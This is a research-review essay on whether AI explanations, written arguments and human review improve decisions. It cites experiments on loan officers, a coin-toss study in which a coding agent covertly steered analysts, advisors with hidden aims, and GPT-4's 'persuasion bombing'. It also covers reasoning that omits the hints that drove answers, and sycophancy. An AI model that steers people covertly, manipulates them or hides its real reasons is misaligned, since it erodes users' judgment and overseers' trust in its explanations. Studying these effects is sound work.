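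The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two, participants judged whether 50 reviews, of either beers or books, were positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was built on RoBERTa, an early language model, and was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. Some participants saw only its answer and its confidence. Others also saw the most influential words highlighted in the review, or a short argument for the answer to a law question, which one of the researchers had adapted from a test-preparation book. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and could earn a bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they could not reach by copying the AI.

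On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. This synergy also appeared in the other two tasks. When the beer reviews also had highlighted words, people scored 88%, which was not a significant difference, and explanations did not significantly change overall scores on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, which is what we would expect if explanations simply made people trust the AI more.

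The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, showing its explanation made people about 5% more accurate than showing only its confidence. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's obvious mistakes taught participants to rely on it less.

Displayed confidence was hard to improve on because it already pointed to most of the AI's errors. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Bansal and colleagues tried an adaptive display that highlighted evidence for both answers when confidence was low. Participants became more willing to disagree with the AI on those reviews, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw adaptive highlights chosen by a person called the AI's assistance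 useful, against 57% of those who saw only confidence.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people find a model's mistakes more easily when they can read the whole model. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula, which multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its output, and the formula used either two features or eight. The researchers chose apartments so that all four groups saw the same predictions, with one partial exception, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

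People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version, although following the predictions would have made them more accurate.

To see whether people could catch a serious error, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than those who couldn't. They also made larger errors on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which was the exception to the identical predictions. The results were much the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices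 scaled down to the national median.

The formula seems to have distracted people from the apartment. In a third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual layout, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The participants were members of the public, and in the first two experiments they received the same pay however well they did, so the results may not apply to an estate agent working on commission. But they show that someone can understand a model well and still miss a case it handles badly.

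Attention also varies from case to case. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants' attention to an explanation depended on how surprising it was, though the researchers had assumed they would examine every explanation with equal care. If attention does depend on surprise, a wrong answer with a plausible explanation may get little scrutiny.

People can also overrule a readable model too often. MIT Sloan describes a field experiment at a fashion company in which staff who allocated stock were more inclined to overrule an algorithm they could interpret than one they couldn't. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the readable one led to more stockouts and lower sales. Being able to read the model didn't help these staff judge when to depart from it, nor did it help the apartment buyers, who corrected their model too little.

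### Small gains and missing feedback

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of classification tasks. People who had AI advice with explanations did much better than people with no help (a standardised difference of 0.52). Their advantage over people who had the advice alone was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If officers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 files in 100, a gain of 0.09 is slightly less than one extra correct file per 100.

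Even that estimate may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in studies that Haag rated at high risk of bias and 0.05 in those at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, with an interval that just included zero. No kind of explanation was clearly better than the others. Feature attribution averaged 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but chance could easily explain these differences.

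The October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers generative AI, seems more encouraging. Augmentation was greater in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). But Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* and found negative synergy in most of the experiments with explanations. The exceptions tended to be experiments with outcome feedback, where participants learned the right answer after making their decisions.

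| Experiments in the 2024 data | Effect sizes | Synergy (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without outcome feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with outcome feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Among experiments with explanations, synergy was about 0.60 higher in those that also gave feedback (interval 0 to 0.94), while feedback made no detectable difference in experiments without explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience how reliable the AI is. For example, an officer might learn that estimates based on one bad year of income are often wrong, and start to doubt the model when she sees that explanation.

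This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and the 24 effect sizes come from only four studies. None of the studies in the data experimentally varied whether participants got feedback, so the comparison is correlational. Berger and colleagues added other features of the experiments to the analysis one at a time to see whether they could explain the pattern, and its direction held. But with so few studies, several features together could still explain it.

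In Bansal's study, one of the four, participants who had feedback and explanations achieved synergy, but those who had feedback and only a confidence score did just as well. The study therefore counts toward the positive average for explanations with feedback, even though the explanations added nothing to the overall score. Bansal and colleagues had also deliberately matched the AI's accuracy to that of people, which makes synergy easier to reach.

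The syntheses are easier to reconcile once it is clear what each one compares. Suppose officers get 70 files right alone, 73 with the model's advice and 74 with advice and an explanation, while the model alone gets 75. The explanation adds one correct file, which is roughly Haag's average. It raises augmentation from 3 files to 4, in line with Vaccaro's update, but synergy is still negative because the officers get one file fewer right than the model alone.

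The choice of AI may also explain part of both patterns. If researchers who test explanations tend to use a more accurate AI, their experiments will show more augmentation and less synergy even if nobody reads the explanations. The *p*-value in Vaccaro's update and the −0.31 in Berger's reanalysis both come from comparing different experiments, so neither isolates the effect of explanations. Haag's 0.09 is the better guide because it comes from comparing people who saw an explanation with people in the same study who didn't. It is a weaker guide to current language models, whose explanations are often written arguments that may contain new information about the case.

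Few studies have tested the effect of feedback. Berger and colleagues cite a survey of 124 studies of human–AI decisions, of which only six gave participants feedback. In the 2024 data, the typical study was a single session with about 30 decisions and no practice, which leaves little chance to learn how an AI behaves. In three studies with records of each decision, they found that participants followed a better-performing AI more over time when they had useful signals to learn from. A bank would struggle to provide such signals because a borrower may default years after the decision, and the bank can't observe whether refused applicants would have repaid.

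### When checking is cheaper than redoing

Some explanations let a person check the AI's answer immediately, even without experience of the AI. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that being checkable in this way makes an explanation useful for a decision, and that it matters little whether the explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning. In the paper's example, if an AI reports only that there is a way through a maze, a person has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can see whether it crosses a wall. This check can be one-sided, since a path that crosses a wall is wrong but does not prove that the maze has no exit. Some problems in computer science likewise have solutions that are slow to find but quick to check.

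*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes people as weighing effort against benefit. They can accept the AI's answer with no effort, or make the effort to check it or do the task themselves. In a simple version, if the AI is wrong with probability *e* and catching an error is worth *B*, a check that takes effort *c* is worthwhile when *eB* is greater than *c*. Suppose the loan model is wrong on one file in ten and the officer values catching an error at an hour of her time. She should be willing to spend up to six minutes checking each file. Reworking a file takes thirty, so without a quicker check she accepts the estimate. If the explanation points her to a question that she can settle with a three-minute phone call, she makes the call. If the explanation takes twenty minutes to work through, she still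 accepts the estimate.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning in five experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI that helped them find the exit of a maze. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder ones, explanations reduced the number of wrong answers they accepted. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to check, and people also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned more money. In the last experiment, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes. Because the researchers varied the effort required and the rewards, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of published studies, though it comes from a puzzle with a definite answer.

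This account fits much of the earlier evidence. Bansal's participants needed about 17 seconds to judge a review, and highlighted words save little of that time because people still have to check whether the rest of the review contradicts them. Someone who reads the apartment formula can confirm the model's arithmetic but can't confirm that a third bathroom is worth $350,000 in a one-bedroom apartment. The note about the unusual layout took seconds to read and pointed to the mistake.

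Fok and Weld also sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. All five results with verifiable answers showed synergy, including the mazes and several question-answering tasks. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. The split may be cleaner than it should be, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, and some of the cases are matters of judgment.

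Their claim that explanations are useful only for verification is harder to accept. In Haag's data, feature attribution had a small positive effect even though it rarely lets anyone verify an answer. This effect may have come from greater trust in a good AI, but the pooled accuracy scores can't show whether it did. Berger's feedback result, if it holds up, would also mean that people can learn when to distrust an AI without being able to verify any single answer when deciding.

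Many important decisions are also predictions, which nobody can verify at the time. When a loan officer sees an estimate of whether an applicant will repay, the display can show her which facts the estimate depends on, and she can check those. If it depends on a fall in his income, she can call his employer to find out whether the fall was temporary. If it was, she still doesn't know whether he will repay, but she knows that the model relied on outdated information.

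### Declining to look

Even an easy check doesn't help if the loan officer doesn't recognise its value or would rather not know the result. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found evidence of both problems in experiments on lending decisions.

One of them closely resembles the parental leave case. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes an AI that labelled a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants first stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. The amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, although the explanation should have become more valuable, because they now had good reason to discount the label if the gap had caused it. The amount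 rose, by 23.7%, only when participants received guidance on how the two pieces of information fitted together. People with private information may therefore fail to ask for the explanation that would let them use it.

The main experiment tested whether people avoid explanations that could make a profitable decision uncomfortable. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that Chan recruited 2,512 people online to act as loan officers and decide how to allocate real $10,000 loans between pairs of unemployed borrowers. In each pair, the AI rated one borrower as having less than a 10% chance of default and the other more than 90%. Participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see an explanation of it, which might reveal that race or gender had influenced the rating. Some received a fixed 50-cent bonus. The others could earn a dollar if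 the loan was repaid, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the research.

About 80% of participants looked at the prediction, but only about 45% looked at the explanation when they had the choice. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to seek the prediction, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference between the two groups almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' demographic details with arbitrary ones, so participants were not simply avoiding extra reading.

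Explanations did affect people's decisions. When they showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk rating, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards splitting the money equally. This correction differs from spotting the three-bathroom apartment because the AI's recommendation still maximised expected profit. Participants who departed from it did so because they objected to how the AI had reached it. A bank that measured only repayment would count their overrides as mistakes.

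The bonus was only a dollar, and the participants had no supervisor, customers or professional reputation to consider, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a real bank. But other people did hold participants responsible for not looking. Chan let third parties penalize participants who had a stake in repayment and had accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had affected the rating.

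## Do an AI's written arguments inform people or steer them?

An AI's written arguments both inform people and steer them, and people are poor at telling which has happened. In one experiment, researchers secretly told language models to argue for an option picked by a coin toss, and most people adopted it. In another experiment where the models were secretly told which option to argue for, many people moved towards a worse choice. Whether people are wrong to follow such arguments depends on how much an argument reveals about the right answer, which few experiments have measured.

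Suppose the model shows the loan officer a paragraph instead of a list of factors. It recommends refusal, citing the applicant's fall in income last year and debts that leave little room for another payment. She types that he was on parental leave. The model replies that going back to work doesn't restore a year of lost savings. Even if all of this is true, the model could have written an equally fluent case for granting the loan, and the fall in income may not be what led it to recommend refusal.

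### Stated reasons and actual causes

A written rationale is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. One way to test this is to change part of the input and check whether the answer changes and whether the rationale mentions what was changed. For example, a bank might submit the same loan application twice, changing only the applicant's district, and get one refusal and one approval. If both rationales discuss only the applicant's income, they leave out the fact that changed the answer.

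In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models acknowledge what influenced their answers. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current systems. The researchers also planted the influence themselves, which makes it easier to detect than one that comes from training.

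When researchers haven't planted the influence they are looking for, they need a good baseline. *Value leakage*, an Alignment Forum post about hidden influences on a language model's answers, reports that Claude's estimates varied with the AI company named in the question. A commenter replied that Google's Gemini showed most of the same shift when the company was Anthropic, Claude's developer. The shift was therefore weak evidence that Claude favoured its own developer.

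Whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the AI's actual reasons, matters more for a loan decision than for Fok and Weld's maze, because a loan officer can check only the stated reasons, not the answer itself. If an applicant was refused because of his district but the explanation cites his income, the officer who calls his employer will be checking something that didn't cause the refusal.

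### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin controlled what caused an AI's advice. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of working out what an intervention changed, to analyse data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on its Claude Opus 4.8 model. Anthropic conducted the study.

The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a paid advisory service. The board was deciding whether to expand the service or end it, and would expand it if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. To reach an estimate, the analysts had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. For each analyst and each choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without inventing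 data, and to concede if the evidence clearly went against it. The follow rates in the table come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026).

| Choice | Options | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time on enrolled and other farms, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
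| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

Overall, analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time, where 50% would mean it had no influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues also found that analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). The two figures are consistent if the agent's preference decided 72% of the choices and analysts would have made the other 28% the same way regardless. Half of that 28% would match the agent's coin-toss preference by chance, adding 14 points to the 72 for a total of 86%.

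*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even when analysts had stated a preference first, they often switched if the agent disagreed. Across 38 such cases, they switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed, according to 凤凰网. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan, but when the agent objected to two of his choices, he told it to use its own recommendation.

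After the task, the analysts explained in writing why they had chosen each option over the other. They remembered most of their choices correctly, and 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident in their recommendation as those who had resisted at least once (71 and 73 out of 100).

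The 15% is easy to overinterpret, because an analyst asked why she chose yield per hectare could honestly give the agent's reason, if she found it convincing, without saying where she had heard it. Still, a reader of these explanations would rarely learn that an AI had influenced the choice. People also misreport influences that have nothing to do with AI. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which a manipulated listing price swayed estate agents and students equally. The students admitted its influence, while most of the estate agents credited the property's features and their own judgment.

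### From small choices to the recommendation

A coin toss also decided which final recommendation the agent favoured, but this preference had a smaller direct effect. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). With 50 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

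By then, though, earlier choices had largely determined the recommendation. Suppose the service raises output by 6% on the 40% of member farms that enrolled, and would raise it by 0.5% on the rest. An analyst who covers only enrolled farms reports 6% and recommends expansion, while one who covers all members reports 2.7% (0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 0.5) and recommends closure. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the agent's preferences correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or close, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis leaves out analysts who recommended neither.

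A manager who reviews only the last step could therefore see an analyst disagree with the agent and still get the result that the agent's earlier advice had made likely. Checking the analysis for errors wouldn't reveal the agent's influence either, because every choice was defensible.

No random assignment varies an ordinary agent's advice from one analyst to the next. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If each analyst followed the agent on 86% of choices, with each choice independent of the others, about 55% of analysts would match it on all four analytic choices (0.86⁴). A board that commissioned five analyses could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of such a false consensus among teams that use the same model, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家*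 (2026).

Uniformity can also remove a human bias. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) builds on a project in which many teams of social scientists used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A reanalysis had found that the researchers' views on immigration influenced their methods and results. When two coding agents were given an anti-immigration view in the prompt, their average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. But when human teams disagree, readers can see that the answer depends on the method. If every team lets the same agent choose the method, readers won't see this unless someone deliberately runs the alternatives.

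### Was it wrong to follow the agent?

The analysts didn't know about the coin toss. Normally, a capable model's preference for one method is some evidence that the method suits the data, and someone new to farming could sensibly give it weight. Both options were defensible, so accepting the agent's was not a mistake on any single choice. The agent may also have taught the analysts something, since one who had never considered operating costs might read the argument for including them and agree.

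The agent seems to have helped with the technical work too. 凤凰网 reports serious errors in the code or method of 3 of the 50 analyses done with the agent, and 6 of the 11 done without AI. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. The group without AI was very small, and its analysts had chosen to work that way, so they may have differed in skill from the start. Still, a bank that banned AI to protect its analysts' independence might well get worse analyses.

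The agent may have had an unusually easy task. It was instructed to take sides, and all the analysts worked on the same invented data. They knew the methods but not the field, and just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An agricultural economist with firm views on yield might have resisted more. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, though this is very unlikely to explain a 72-point effect.

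Still, people's willingness to follow good arguments doesn't fully explain the result. Analysts who had weighed the cases for both options should have reached much the same conclusion whichever one the agent preferred. In this experiment, reversing the agent's preference usually reversed their choice. Most analysts had therefore either weighed only one case and trusted the agent that it was better, or simply gone along with the agent.

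Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another experiment, by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to choose or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had four options, one designed to be best and three to be worse. Some participants consulted a neutral AI advisor. Others consulted an advisor with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, or one that had the same aim and also used established influence tactics. The two misaligned advisors multiplied the odds of preferring the worse option by about five to eight. The shift reached 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones.

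Even so, 87% and 79% of participants called the two misaligned advisors helpful with financial decisions, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. A company that judged advisors by user ratings would see a difference, but would be unlikely to guess how much harm the misaligned advisors had done.

### Doubts that meet more argument

Unlike a bar chart of influential features, a language model can answer back. Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) questioned GPT-4 about a fictitious company's clothing brands, one of which they had to recommend for investment. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. When consultants challenged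 an analysis, GPT-4 tended to defend it with appeals to credibility, logic and emotion rather than reconsider it. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". The model also sent large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*

When an AI supplies a lot of material, checking it takes more effort, so by the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues, people are less likely to do it. If a loan officer asks a question and gets a four-page reply, accepting the answer without checking it starts to look sensible. She may also take the length of the reply as a sign that the model has looked at the file again.

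When someone questions a model's answer, how much she should learn from the reply depends on how differently the model behaves when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose it is right on 80% of the files she questions, and stands by its answer 95% of the time when it is right and 85% of the time when it is wrong. When it stands firm, the chance that it is right rises only from 80% to 82%. If it stood firm in just 30% of the cases where it was wrong, the chance would rise to 93%. A model that always gives way is also uninformative, because it does so whether it is right or wrong. This is a real possibility. Requarth cites a 2026 study in which 11 models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did.

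A catalogue of tactics doesn't show how many consultants gave up a doubt that was correct, and GPT-4 is several generations old. But there is other evidence that trusting the model could make the consultants' work worse. The BCG Henderson Institute reports that participants using GPT-4 did 23% worse than those without it on a business problem beyond the model's abilities. Even those warned about wrong answers did not challenge its output.

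Long conversations don't necessarily help people find errors either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people consulted a language model on factual questions. Those who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to answer correctly. They may have talked longer because they found the questions harder, so this doesn't prove that the extra conversation caused the wrong answers. But it weakens the earlier suggestion that people succeeded by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues think people may have succeeded partly through the simpler strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

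### Showing the case for both answers

An obvious remedy is to have the model argue for each option. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people recruited online, using questions that were hard without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Everyone could question the model freely, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

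Those arguments made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Both can be true because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong. In 100 questions, if the second argument helps people reject 5 more of the 25 wrong answers but also makes them reject 5 more of the 75 right ones, their score doesn't change. The adaptive highlights that Bansal and colleagues tried on reviews had a similar result.

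A bank might still want the format if wrongly following the AI is much worse than wrongly rejecting it. If a missed error does twice as much harm as a lost right answer, the same exchange of 5 for 5 is worth making. Neither option was wrong for the farming analysts, so the reason to show them both cases would be to make them aware that they were making a choice.

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. One group also received the model's guidance on evaluating the claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Researching claims online therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check, particularly if the model's answer determines what people search for.

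Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could also ask for the user's view before giving their own. The apartment experiments give this some support, because pricing first helped people correct the model. But 60% of analysts abandoned a preference they had stated, which suggests that going first isn't enough if the agent then argues only for the other side. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, proposes instructing the agent to state each choice explicitly and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This would have suited the farming task, where the agent rarely offered such reasons, but the experiment did not test it.

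### Telling learning from deference

Neither self-reports nor agreement rates will show whether the AI's arguments informed the analysts or steered them. The analysts often left their reliance on the AI out of their accounts. Agreement rates don't distinguish an analyst who understood the argument for yield per hectare from one who followed the agent to finish quickly.

Experimenters could measure how much an argument's soundness matters by keeping the AI's recommendation fixed and varying the argument. Suppose 50% of analysts choose an option without advice, 86% choose it after a sound argument, and 80% choose it after an argument that misdescribes the data. The sound argument then adds 36 percentage points and the flawed one adds 30, so most of the influence comes from deference to the AI or to fluent writing. If only 55% chose the option after the flawed argument, most of the influence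 would come from the sound argument's merits.

For choices with no right answer, researchers could repeat the coin toss but give every analyst the best case for both options. If the 72-point effect nearly disappeared, one-sided information would explain most of it, and showing both cases would be a good remedy. If the effect stayed near 72 points, analysts would be following the agent's endorsement despite seeing the opposing case. A later task without the agent could test whether analysts had learned to use the argument when it applies and not otherwise.

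People may agree with an AI's conclusion while rejecting its reasons, or the reverse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates the two by showing each participant three advisors' responses to eight everyday dilemmas. One advisor matches the participant's values in both its decisions and its reasons, one only in its decisions, and one only in its reasons. Participants then choose which advisors they would consult on new tasks, allow to draft something for review, or allow to act for them. The design measures which advisors people trust, not whether the advice is right. But an advisor that reaches the right decision for the wrong reasons is likely to fail when the case changes, and people who look only at its decisions would have no warning.

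## Can a human reviewer catch an algorithm's mistakes?

Reviewers catch some of an algorithm's mistakes, but in experiments they miss many, including obvious ones. They also overturn correct decisions. If the algorithm is rarely wrong, even a fairly careful reviewer can add more errors than she removes.

So far, the loan officer has used the model's output to make her own decision. Suppose instead that the model decides, and she reviews each decision before the bank acts on it.

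### What the reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat oversight as a way to reduce risk and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. Epistemic access means she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and how to avert it. Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. Self-control means she can choose a course of action and follow through with it, which takes both attention and freedom. Fitting intentions mean she wants to reduce the risk. All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the job.

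Suppose the model refuses the applicant who had been on parental leave. An officer who never spoke to him lacks epistemic access, because nothing in the file explains why his income fell. Another officer knows about the leave but lacks causal power, because head office routinely reverses overrides. A third officer reaches his file late in the afternoon, after two hundred others, and signs it without taking in the note about his leave, which is a failure of self-control. A fourth reads the note and could grant the loan, but her intentions no longer fit the role, because her bonus depends on how many files she closes and an override means half an hour of paperwork.

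In each case the bank's records show that an officer reviewed the refusal. A better explanation of the model's estimate might have helped the officer who knew nothing about the leave, but not the other three.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that someone with epistemic access, causal power and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. People seem to see their own role in a similar way. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash.

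### When checking adds errors

Even if a review meets the four conditions, whether it is worth having also depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. Suppose the model decides 1,000 applications and gets 20 wrong. The officer catches 70% of the mistakes, so she corrects 14 and misses 6. She also wrongly overturns 5% of the 980 right decisions, which creates 49 new errors and raises the bank's total from 20 to 55.

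If a share *e* of decisions is wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones and overturns a share *f* of the right ones, her review removes *ec* errors per decision and adds (1 − *e*)*f*. It reduces errors only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. For a model that is wrong on 2% of cases, she must be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. This officer is only 14 times as likely. If she caught 70% of the mistakes, her review would reduce errors only if she overturned at most 1.4% of the right decisions. Even if she caught every mistake, the limit would be 2%.

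The officer judges 94.5% of the files correctly, but the model judges 98% correctly. With the same skill, she would reduce errors only if the model were wrong on more than about one case in 15. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* sets out the argument, made by critics of human review, that a reviewer adds noise when the AI is consistently better. On these numbers, the critics are right about this model but would be wrong about one that errs on 10% of cases, because her review would cut its errors from 100 to 75.

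Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If the model's mistakes are missed cancers and a wrongful overturn means one unnecessary scan, catching 14 cancers may justify the 49 scans. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the review is worthwhile if catching a mistake does more than 3.5 times as much good as a wrongful overturn does harm.

The number of errors also depends on how the bank handles her objections. Suppose it sends her 63 overrides to an equally skilled colleague and overturns a decision only if both of them disagree with the model. If their errors are unrelated, they correct about 10 of the 20 mistakes and create only 2 or 3 new ones, leaving about 13 wrong decisions. Two people reading the same file will often make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller.

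### Heart sounds and a failing AI

The arithmetic treats the reviewer's skill as fixed, but her catch rate may depend on how well the AI has been doing. Her work matters most when a system that has been reliable starts to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) staged such a failure between October 2023 and May 2024. They asked 48 people with medical training to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. Participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had scripted its answers to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something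 was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Researchers call the second approach cognitive forcing because it makes people think about a case before they can rely on the AI.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten cases to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants must have agreed with it in 42% of those cases. Some participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, and the accuracy of these unassisted answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks. People with the AI did worse than the AI alone in the first block. In the last three, they did better than the AI alone but worse than the unassisted baseline, so there was no synergy in any block.

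Only 12.5% of participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Someone who was right 80% of the time alone, and whose errors were unrelated to the AI's, would have disagreed with it on about three of the first ten recordings and eight of the last ten. But participants weren't given the right answers, so a disagreement didn't show them who was wrong. Those who answered first lost confidence in their own answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

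Answering first brought no overall benefit. In the last block, participants who answered first scored 52% and the others scored 65%. With 24 people in each group and widely spread scores, the 95% interval for that 13-point difference runs from roughly −2 to 27 points. This is evidence against a large benefit in that block, but it doesn't establish that answering first did harm.

The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors. Controlling for experience did not change the conclusions. The collapse to zero was also probably more abrupt than most real faults, and the trial can't separate its effect from that of the mismatched pictures. Doctors on a ward would have the advantage of being able to examine the patient, but they would also be tired and short of time.

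### A wrong grade from a colleague or a machine

Heart sounds are hard to judge, so some participants may have been unable to recognize a mistake. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) removed that difficulty. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw only one, which deserved a 2. A randomly assigned label attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or to an algorithm, and the teachers then gave their own grade.

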